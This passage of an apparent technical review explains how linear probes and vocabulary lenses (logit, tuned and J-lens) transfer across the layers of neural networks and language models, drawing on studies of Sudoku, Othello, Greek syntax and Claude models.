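*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* quantifies such a matrix by comparing the average length of a row's above-chance stretch with that of the diagonal. The two are equal if the above-chance region is a perfect square. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of skilled typists. They could decode a letter for a total of 1.1 seconds, but the decoder trained at the keystroke worked for only 0.28 seconds, about a quarter as long. To make the same comparison for a network, one would count layers instead of seconds.

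The comparison between brains and networks works because an electrode stays in place, so the fifth number in a recording always comes from the same spot. The residual stream has a similar property.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each word from the subject to the main verb to predict from this memory whether the verb was singular or plural. The classifiers for the words in between worked on one another's activations, but transfer to and from the subject and the verb was poor. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the model holds the information in at least two formats, one for the short term around the subject and one for carrying it across the sentence. They also trained classifiers on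 one component of the network and tested them on the others, which is close to a layer matrix. The upper layer's hidden activation and memory cell encoded the information in similar ways.

### A sharp edge in the Sudoku network

Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku transformer has an unusually clean layer matrix. The network learned from step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles and completes 97.5% of new grids correctly.

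The first step was to find out what the network represents. Probes for the digit in each of the 81 squares never got above 80% accuracy. The 243 probes for whether a digit is already in a given row, column or box did far better, with a perfect score in the middle layers. This score is strict because, for each digit, the probes have to be right about all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once. If each were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 27 would be right only 44% of the time.

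Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the full set of probes at each of the eight layers and scored every set at every other layer. The probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers, while those from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among themselves. They conclude that the early layers do not represent the board in this way, and that the representation appears at layer 4 and stays the same through layer 7.

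The second half of this conclusion is secure, because a fixed readout can't score almost perfectly across four layers unless the direction and the threshold both carry over. The first half depends on how well each probe does on its own layer. The probes reach a near-perfect AUC there only from layer 4 onward, so the early probes had little to learn from, and their failure on other layers isn't evidence of a second format. But when Kniazev and Fijalkow patched activations in the early layers along the probe directions, the network's preferred move still changed in at least 95% of cases, so the early probes may have picked up something related to the board that isn't yet in a form they can read well.

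Their second test, described in the first section, kept the layer fixed and varied the position in the solution, so it measures temporal generalisation in the literal sense. The strict accuracy fell towards zero, while the AUC stayed at 1.0 for layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 at layer 8.

Only the threshold was wrong, because each digit is present in more rows, columns and boxes as the grid fills. In a puzzle with 27 clues, each digit appears three times on average. Since it can't repeat in a row, column or box, it is present in 9 of the grid's 27 rows, columns and boxes. In the finished grid it is present in all 27. The layer matrix also uses the strict accuracy, so a low score there could come from either a bad threshold or a bad direction.

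### Greek word order in a language model

Large language models have messier matrices. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) uses the neuroscience method to study syntax in Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model based on Llama 3.1. In Greek, "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" mean the same thing, because word endings mark who did what. The probes classified sentences as subject-first, the usual order, or verb-first. The main experiment used 128 sentences built from templates, so that both versions of a sentence contained the same words.

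As a check, they also trained probes on the part of each sentence before the word order becomes visible. These probes stayed at chance in every layer, as they should. On the rest of the sentence, the scores rose above chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell back towards chance in the last layers. The transfer matrix showed that a probe trained at one layer between about 5 and 19 worked at many other layers in that range.

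Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 pooled together and tested it on each earlier layer. Over a run of early layers, its AUC was significantly below chance, and it classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. The probes' weights also changed sign around layer 22. They conclude that the late layers recode the word order towards the usual form rather than just losing it. The same pattern appeared in two related models and in a larger set of 1,024 sentences.

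The 99.3% is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the probe also gave the same label to 98.0% of the sentences that really did have the usual order. It was labelling nearly everything alike, and its accuracy was 49.3%. A misplaced threshold would produce this result without any reversal. The evidence for a reversal is the AUC and the change of sign. The probes' own scores are also poorest in the late layers, so the pooled probe had a weak signal to learn from there.

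A more basic limitation is that Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained these probes on four summary statistics of each sentence's activations at each layer (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), not on the activations themselves. Their matrix shows that the relation between word order and these statistics is stable in the middle layers and changes in later ones, but a direction in the residual stream could behave differently.

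### Task preferences in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues built their matrix from full activations, using the preference probes on Gemma-3-27B. They trained probes at 20 layers between 3% and 95% of the model's depth and scored each cell by the correlation between predicted and true preferences. Among layers from about 26 on, a probe trained at one layer worked nearly as well at another as the probe trained there. Transfer between the early and late layers was poor in both directions. The early layers' own probes already reached a correlation of about 0.6, so the poor transfer must reflect a difference in format, unlike in the Sudoku network.

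Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as one axis that stays stable across most of the network. The stable block covers a little over half of the network's depth and begins about where adding the vector stops changing Gemma's choices. The layers where a single probe is easiest to reuse are therefore mostly not the ones where the vector most influences the model's behavior.

Within the late block, the cosine between two probes' weights was at least 0.5, and above 0.8 for neighbouring layers. Probes can therefore transfer well even when their directions are up to 60 degrees apart. The cosine treats all directions in activation space alike, but activations vary much more along some than along others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations at layer j, the scores that probes w_i and w_j give there have a correlation of

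(w_i·Σw_j) / √((w_i·Σw_i)(w_j·Σw_j))

The correlation between the two probes' scores equals the cosine between their directions only if the activations vary equally in every direction. The scores will match more closely than the cosine suggests if the activations vary mostly along directions on which the probes agree, and less closely if they vary mostly where the probes differ. The low average cosine that Henry found between early and late concept directions therefore can't be converted into a transfer score without the activations.

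Correlation, like AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It doesn't change if every prediction at a layer is too high by the same amount, or too large by the same factor. Gemma's late block is good evidence of a shared direction, but anyone applying one threshold at layers 30 and 50 would still have to check the predicted values.

Poor transfer from early to later layers can mean either that the format changed or that the early probes never detected the property, and both would leave the same gap in the matrix. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for an emotion and the factors that make it up. Some probes scored very well in the first few layers but did poorly on later layers, where newly trained probes were almost perfect. The study suggests that the early probes relied on superficial cues such as sentence length.

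## Finding out why a probe stops working at another layer

A low score away from the diagonal of a transfer matrix shows that a probe failed, but not why. The activations may have shifted or changed in size, the property's direction may have turned, the encoding may have become nonlinear, or the layer may not hold the information at all. The causes are best checked in that order, because each repair gives the readout more freedom than the one before it:

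1. Keep the probe's direction and reset its threshold, or re-standardise the activations.
2. Train a new linear probe at the other layer. If it works, the direction has changed, and a rotation or other linear map may carry the old probe over.
3. If no linear probe works, train a small nonlinear one.
4. If that fails too, look for the property at another layer or token.

### A two-dimensional example

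Suppose activations have two entries. At the layer where we train the probe, positive examples lie at (1, 0) and negative ones at (−1, 0). The probe w = (1, 0) with b = 0 gives them scores of 1 and −1. The table shows how the same probe performs if a later layer changes the activations.

| Change | Positive examples | Negative examples | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 1 |
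| Shift by 3 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 1 |
| Rotate by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 100% | 1 |
| Rotate by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 |
| XOR pattern | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 50% | 0.5 |
| Remove the information | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 |

The old probe performs at chance in each of the last three rows, so its score can't distinguish them, but new probes can. After the 90° rotation, a new linear probe with w = (0, 1) is perfect. No linear probe can read the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern from layer 4 of the toy network, but a nonlinear probe can, because multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. When both classes lie at (0, 0), no probe can tell them apart.

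Accuracy can mislead here too. In the XOR pattern, a linear probe that thresholds the sum of an example's entries can get three of the four points right. An accuracy of 75% might look like a weak linear signal, but the probe's AUC is still 0.5.

Rotating by 60° halves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which does no harm as long as every example sits exactly at its class's centre. Real classes are spread out. If each is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, then

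AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the class averages along w, divided by σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, d′ is 4 before the rotation and the AUC is 0.998. A 60° rotation cuts d′ to 2 and the AUC to 0.92, a 90° rotation brings it to 0.5, and a 120° rotation to 0.08, because the ranking is now mostly reversed. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the same dependence for a probe that learns to tell squares from circles among red shapes and then has to do so among blue ones. For a given distance between the blue classes, their separation along the probe is proportional to the cosine between the red and the blue direction.

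### A shifted mean or a changed scale

If accuracy is low but AUC is still high, only the threshold is wrong, as it was for Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku probes late in a puzzle. In the shifted example, changing b from 0 to −3 restores perfect accuracy. With some labelled examples from the new layer, one can pick the threshold that classifies them best. Without labels, one can subtract the new layer's mean from its activations, which in the shifted example moves the classes back to (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

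Subtracting the mean works if the new sample has about the same share of positive examples as the old one. If 90% of the new examples are positive, their mean is (3.8, 0), and subtracting it puts the positive class at 0.2 instead of 1. With σ = 0.5, about a third of the positive examples would fall below the threshold.

A change of scale is harmless if the threshold is at zero, but not otherwise. If a later layer halves the activations, the classes move from (4, 0) and (2, 0) to (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the probe with b = −3 labels everything negative. Rescaling the activations to their old overall size fixes this.

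A shift or a uniform change of scale can't alter the AUC, but standardising each entry separately can, because it changes the direction the probe reads if some entries have grown more than others. So if this raises the AUC, the threshold wasn't the only problem.

The right threshold also depends on the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones containing similar alarming words. With the same model, layer and threshold, the same probes caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark. The examples used to set a threshold should therefore resemble the inputs the probe will classify.

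### A changed direction

If a linear probe trained on the new layer works well and the old probe has a much lower AUC there, the property is still linearly readable but along a different direction. With enough labels, the easiest fix is to use the new probe. A map between the layers is useful when labels are scarce, or to test whether the two layers hold the same content in different coordinates.

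The simplest such map is a Procrustes rotation, and fitting it takes no labels. One runs the same texts through the network, subtracts each layer's mean, and puts the activations of the two layers into matrices X and Y, with one row per text. The rotation R that makes XR as close as possible to Y comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

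The old probe's weights w then become Rᵀw at the new layer. In the 90° rotation example, this turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

This repair works well even between different models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted rotations between six language models, using 600 unlabelled sentences and activations from 60% of the way through each network. On three tasks about the prompt, such as detecting whether it was unsafe, the moved probes achieved 94 to 99.5% of the gain in AUC over chance (0.5) that the new model's own probes achieved. On a test of truthfulness, they achieved 86% of it.

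Ridge regression and small neural networks, which are more flexible than a rotation, matched the activations more closely with up to 20,000 sentences, but the probes they moved performed worse. Alpman and Altun attribute this to flexible maps shrinking some directions much more than others, which distorts the probe's direction. A rotation avoids this because it preserves lengths and angles. How closely a map fits unlabelled activations is therefore a poor basis for choosing it, and a few labelled examples at the new layer are a better test.

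The type of probe also matters. Probes that used the difference between the class averages worked better after the move than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.91 on XSTest and 0.78 against 0.70 on a set of mathematics problems. Logistic regression can put a lot of weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. This can help on the original model, but it makes the probe more sensitive to small errors in the map. On the truthfulness test, replacing a probe that made slight use of such directions with a plain difference of averages lowered the AUC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it after the move from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe that works best at one layer may therefore not work best when moved to another.

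Alpman and Altun moved probes between models, not layers, so the advice applies here only by analogy. Moving a probe between layers should be easier in one respect, because the labels are the same for every layer of a model. In their worst result, the AUC of a logistic regression probe that predicts whether a model will give in to a user's opinion fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because different models give in on different prompts and so have different labels.

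### How much concept directions turn

Henry's comparison of early and late concept directions gives an idea of how common this cause is. It covers 493 combinations of concept and model, with about 250 pairs of sentences for each concept. One sentence in each pair expresses the concept and the other doesn't. At every layer, Henry measured the distance between the two groups of activations relative to their spread. This separation rises and falls with depth, and he divided each network into zones at the low points between peaks, with an average of about two zones per concept.

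The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations. The average depends on where the zones begin and end, since the direction can turn further over a longer zone. The sharpest turn between neighbouring layers averaged a cosine of about 0.62, or roughly 52°, and hardly depends on zone length.

Some of the apparent turning is estimation error. To measure this, Henry split the sentences in half and estimated each direction twice at the same layer. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.970. But he did this in seven models and only at the layer where separation peaks, where the estimates should be most reliable. At the start of a zone the groups are harder to tell apart, so even a direction that hadn't turned would probably give a cosine below 0.970. Henry makes this point himself and thinks estimation error is unlikely to explain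 the whole gap, which seems right given the gap's size.

In Gemma-2-2B, the two halves agreed only to 0.76 at the peak. The concepts were still easy to read there, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.999 on held-out sentences. The model spreads each concept over many more dimensions than other models do, so 250 pairs are too few to pin down a single direction. One should therefore estimate a direction twice at each layer before concluding that it has turned between two layers.

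Henry also ignored the sign of the cosine, so he would have counted a completely reversed direction as unchanged, even though the reversal would take a probe's AUC from 1 to 0.

Directions may turn while a concept forms, so Henry tested whether it is better to extract one after it settles. The test deleted the concept's direction from the activations and measured how much closer together the two groups were at the final layer. Deleting the direction just after each zone worked better than deleting it at the peak of separation in 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2%). But the layer after a zone is always deeper than the peak, and a later deletion leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared the layers after each zone with others at a similar depth, deletion after the zone worked better in only 53.3% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance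 (p = 0.456).

An earlier version of this control seemed to favour the settled directions in 94.5% of cases, but it deleted directions at two or three layers on one side of the comparison and at a single, usually much shallower, layer on the other. The second version of the paper withdraws the claim. The remaining results support choosing later layers when deleting a concept, but they provide little evidence about reading one, because Henry did not compare the probes' accuracy. The direction also keeps moving after it has "settled". One layer beyond the end of a zone, its cosine with the settled direction averaged 0.83.

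### Turning and adding

When concepts' directions turn between layers, one rotation may not undo the change for every concept at once. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested this on small language models with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. The measurements come from the five models that trained successfully, out of nine trained with different random seeds.

Concept directions turned by about 29° from one layer to the next. Oskin fitted a Procrustes rotation to about 250,000 token activations, then applied it to the concept directions. It predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they didn't move. The rotation also worked on other texts. Because it was fitted without concept labels, this is good evidence for a translated readout. However, the result covers only neighbouring layers in small models, and errors could add up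 across more layers.

We should expect some turning between layers unless training counteracts it. If we approximate what a layer adds to the activation h by Ah, where A is a matrix, the next activation is (I + A)h. A symmetric A would only stretch activations along fixed axes, but most matrices aren't symmetric, and an asymmetric A can also turn them. For example, if a layer adds a copy of the activation, rotated by 90° and scaled to 0.55 times its length, the sum points 29° away from the original. In Oskin's models, A was almost as asymmetric as a random matrix.

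The effect of a 29° turn per layer depends on whether successive turns go the same way. Three turns the same way in one plane add up to 87°, so the cosine between the first and last directions is 0.05. If each turn goes in a new direction, the cosines multiply, giving 0.875³ ≈ 0.67. In the two-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, these cosines would mean AUCs of about 0.56 and 0.97. After six turns the same way in one plane, the direction would be almost exactly reversed. The turning rate per layer therefore can't predict whether a probe will transfer, and one has to measure over the whole distance between the two layers.

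The rotation describes how the concept directions move, but not how the model arrives at its answer. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation of the full activations captured only 0.38 of the change. About 64% of the layer 11 activation was new content that no rotation of the earlier one could produce, and the activations became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation can't do. When activations were decoded with the model's own output matrix, the final prediction became the top choice at layer 9.2 on average, and for 39% of tokens only at the last layer. The last few MLPs wrote almost all of the answer. Oskin concludes that the model adds the answer to the residual stream late rather than rotating it into place.

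This is important for anyone moving a probe backwards. A rotation may carry a concept probe from layer 6 to layer 5, because both layers hold the concept. It can't carry a probe for the model's answer from layer 11 to layer 5 if the component that the probe reads was only written at layer 10. (A linear map trained to predict the output from layer 5 is a different tool, since it can use whatever else at that layer hints at the answer.)

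### Why a low cosine can be harmless

Additive writing also explains why a probe can keep working after a large change in the concept's direction. In the earlier example, the classes were at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If a later layer adds new information about the property in the second entry, they might move to (1, 3.4) and (−1, −3.4). The direction between the classes has then turned by 74°, and its cosine with the old one is 0.28, about the same as Henry's average. The old probe still gives scores of 1 and −1 because it uses only the first entry. A true rotation by 74° would have cut the scores to 0.28 and −0.28.

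The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't tell us whether the old signal has weakened or a stronger one has appeared beside it. What matters to the probe is

d′ = (w·Δ) / √(w·Σw)

where Δ is the difference between the class averages at the new layer and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The cosine ignores the length of Δ and the spread along w. For the same reason, a high cosine doesn't guarantee transfer, since the classes can blur together if the unrelated variation along w grows.

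*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives real examples, again between models rather than layers. The study trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to distilled versions, which had been trained further on text written by a stronger reasoning model. Distillation turned the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

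If rotation were the only change and the classes were round Gaussian clouds, a transferred probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82 to 86%. The probes kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the movement was at right angles to their weights. A small change in AUC can still reflect a real loss of separation, because AUC becomes less sensitive to separation as it approaches 1. The Llama probe kept the least separation, 88%, and had an AUC of 0.897 on the distilled model, compared with 0.930 for that model's own probe.

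The study also shows that a cosine depends heavily on how it is calculated. The cosines between safety directions were stable when each coordinate was scaled by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this scaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result, so the cosines within a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts went into the estimate. Comparing the weights of trained probes gave lower cosines than comparing the differences between class averages, because two regularised probes can differ even if the underlying directions agree. A transfer score is therefore better evidence than any cosine.

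### Nonlinear encodings

If a new linear probe also fails, the layer may still represent the property nonlinearly. For example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear ones did poorly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same eight-layer network. Linear probes predicting whether each square was black, white or empty never got above 75% accuracy at any layer, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. But a linear probe reached 99.6% when predicting whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

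A black disc belongs to the current player on black's turns and to the opponent on white's turns. A disc's colour is therefore the XOR of its owner and whose turn it is. The network had a linear encoding of the owner rather than the colour. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses this encoding by adding the new directions to the activations to change a disc's owner. The average number of errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board fell from 2.7 to 0.1.

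Similarly, in the Sudoku network, linear probes for the digit in each square did badly, but Kniazev and Fijalkow found that linear probes for which digits could still go in a square were perfect from layer 4 to layer 6. A digit can go in an empty square only if it is missing from the row, the column and the box, and comparing a weighted sum of these three facts with a threshold is enough to check this. When a linear probe fails, the network may be tracking a different version of the property, and it is worth checking for this before trying a more powerful probe.

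If relabelling doesn't help, Lee and Kondor offer a principled next step. They prove that the only families of probes with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients that survive every invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, are polynomials up to a given degree. (The probe's output has to be a weighted sum of fixed functions for the theorem to apply.) Linear probes are the first degree, and the second adds products of pairs of entries. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a full second-degree probe has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a cheaper version built on the product of two weighted sums:

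(v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂)

With v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and no biases, this solves the XOR example. On a task that required comparing two tokens, adding one such product raised AUC by 17 to 20 percentage points over a linear probe in Pythia models of several sizes.

Small neural networks are the more common choice. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model begins its answer to predict whether the answer would be right. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a network with one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. The two did about equally well at predicting how hard humans find a question. Gains over a linear probe need a control like Hewitt and Liang's, because the nonlinear probe may have learned to compute the property itself.

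A property can also take up several dimensions without being nonlinear in this sense. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. If the days are evenly spaced, a linear probe pointing at Tuesday gives Tuesday a score of 1 and every other day at most 0.62, so it can detect Tuesday perfectly. No single direction puts all seven days in order, but two linear probes together give a day's position on the circle. Within the circle's plane, a linear probe can pick out any run of neighbouring days, but not the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If a later layer rotated the circle by a seventh of a turn, the Tuesday probe would detect a neighbouring day instead.

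Engels and colleagues found some evidence in Mistral 7B that the points between two days on the circle represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart, but mentioning a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The days seem to be seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, so a classifier with seven categories is a safer readout than an angle.

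### Missing information

A property may be missing from a layer because the network hasn't computed it yet, as with the rows and columns in the first layers of the Sudoku network, or because the network has already discarded it. Changing the probe can't help in either case. But it is difficult to show that the property is missing and not just hard to read.

The usual check is whether a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced information about how something is said, rather than what is said, through models that process speech. At the layers where the representation changed most, small neural networks had no meaningful advantage over linear probes, so a nonlinear encoding is unlikely to explain the losses. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applied the same test to information about contradictions.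 In the late layers, a linear probe had an error rate of 86.1% and a nonlinear one 83.4%. The study lists other possible explanations, including that unrelated activity masks the signal or that the signal is spread over many directions. In either case, a small network trained on limited data could miss the signal.

Failing to decode an answer at one point in a network doesn't show that the model can't produce it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for the task's answer in the activations for 72 combinations of model and task. Two methods that read activations through the model's output vocabulary found it in 62 combinations, and a nonlinear probe found it in five more. Every method failed in the remaining five, yet the model answered correctly in 46 to 90% of cases when a vector representing the task was added to its activations. Later layers may have computed the answer from that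 vector, so the answer need not have been present in the activations that the decoders read.

Language models seem to discard some information at predictable places. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and the ones before it. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means "north" or "east". The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers at the last token of such words, and of names like "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it assembles the meaning of the whole.

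They ruled out an imbalance in the training data as the cause, but they used only linear probes, trained on all kinds of tokens. The last token of a name might therefore still hold the name's pieces in a format of its own. This hardly matters to someone who needs to know the pieces, because a probe can read them from the name's earlier tokens, which don't show the same loss.

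## Reading every layer through the model's output vocabulary

The probes described so far each needed labelled examples of one property. A language model also contains tens of thousands of linear readouts that need no labels. To choose the next token, the model normalises the final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row works like a probe's weights, and its dot product with the normalised vector is that token's score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

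A "lens" applies these readouts to an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The rows of W_U suit the final layer because training adjusted the two to each other, but they may not suit layer 10, where the model may encode the same content differently. The oldest lens, the logit lens, makes no correction for this difference. The tuned lens learns a correction from the model's predictions, and the newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, derives one from the later layers.

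### The logit lens

The logit lens skips all the remaining layers:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U N(h_ℓ))

Here N is the model's final normalisation. Only the activation h_ℓ changes with the layer, so the readout is fixed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions, read this way, moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

The final vector is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting all those additions to zero. This works reasonably well in GPT-2. In BLOOM and the small OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token at more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

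The logit lens also favours some tokens whatever the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens (q) and once for the model's real output (p), and computed

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v))

which is 0 if the two averages agree for every token v. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly speaking, the lens gave the tokens that the model actually favours 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. A token that climbs the logit lens's ranking from layer to layer may therefore be climbing because the bias is fading, not because the model has worked anything out.

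### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues replaced the fixed readout with a translated one:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U N(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ changes the coordinates. Training starts from the logit lens, where A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, and adjusts both to match the lens's prediction to the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and used no labels except the model's own output.

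Belrose and colleagues argued for a separate matrix at each layer because of what they call representational drift. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations at every layer of Pythia 12B, flattened each matrix into a vector, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Without them, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which is the layer W_U is made for.

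They then built a transfer matrix by applying each layer's map to every other layer. Nearby layers could usually share a map with only a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers whose covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Maps transferred worse from layers with the outliers to layers without them than in the other direction.

Covariance can reveal a change of format but can't rule one out. In layers 1 and 2 of the toy network, both entries are +1 or −1 and unrelated to each other, so the two covariance matrices are identical, even though the truth probe doesn't transfer.

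The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

But a map that predicts the answer from an early layer doesn't necessarily show what that layer represents. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, based on tests with Anthropic's Claude models. In one prompt, the model had to think of Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the network's depth onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the output from any early sign of the kind of answer to come, so "Mars" appeared only lower in its ranking,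 and only at some layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's matrices in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost identical to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When they removed b_ℓ, the tuned lens made nearly the same predictions as the logit lens. Its advantage at those layers came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so that advantage is not evidence about the format of the early layers.

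### The J-lens

The J-lens uses the network's own response to small changes instead of training a map to predict the output. If one nudges an activation at layer ℓ slightly, the final vector changes by approximately the nudge multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes with the j-th number at layer ℓ. Because the layers are non-linear, the Jacobian differs from text to text and from token to token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

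J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t}

The average runs over many texts, over every token t in each text, and over the effects on that token and all later ones (t′ ≥ t). The lens is then

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U N(J_ℓh_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, this is the logit lens. The running sum of the residual stream shows what the logit lens leaves out. The final vector is h_ℓ plus the later updates, so at the same token

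∂h_final/∂h_ℓ = I + ∂(later updates)/∂h_ℓ

The first term is what the stream carries forward unchanged, and the second is how the later layers respond to it. The logit lens keeps only the first term, while the J-lens keeps both and adds the effects on later tokens.

Suppose the toy network ends at layer 2, where the second entry holds truth, so the row of W_U for the word "true" is u = (0, 1). At layer 1 the second entry still holds language, so the logit lens would give "true" a high score for every French statement. The Jacobian of the map from layer 1 to layer 2 swaps the two entries. The J-lens applies this Jacobian before u, so its score for "true" depends on truth instead of language.

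One can also move the matrix over to the readout, because

u·(J_ℓh_ℓ) = (J_ℓᵀu)·h_ℓ

At each layer ℓ, every token has its own direction, J_ℓᵀu, called its J-lens vector. These vectors translate the model's output readout to that layer and serve as linear probes for the tokens, without any labels.

Gurnee and colleagues fit the J-lens on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the data language models train on. By default they measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier. Each text needs one backward pass for every entry of the residual-stream vector. This takes a lot of compute, but only once per model. Reading a layer then takes a single matrix multiplication. With as few as 10 texts, the J-lens already beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps, and more texts helped modestly.

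The averaging separates what an activation stands for from how the model is using it at the moment. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" helps to produce "8". In most other texts about spiders, it has nothing to do with that number, so the average leaves a general tendency to mention spiders. The J-lens accordingly lists "spider" in the intermediate layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

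They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two of them. The tuned lens came last. On next-token prediction the order was reversed:

| Lens | Vector it passes to the output matrix | How to get the map | Finding intermediate steps | Predicting the next token |
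|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h_ℓ | No map needed | Second | Second at most layers |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ | Train it to match the final output | Worst | Best |
| J-lens | J_ℓh_ℓ | Average the Jacobian over many texts | Best | Worst at most layers |

The tuned lens is therefore better for stopping a model early and using its current prediction, while the J-lens is better for studying how the model gets to its answer.

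### Three bands of layers

To see how the lens changes with depth, Gurnee and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the J-lens vectors of 25 evenly spaced layers. The layers fell into three bands, with the middle one running from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

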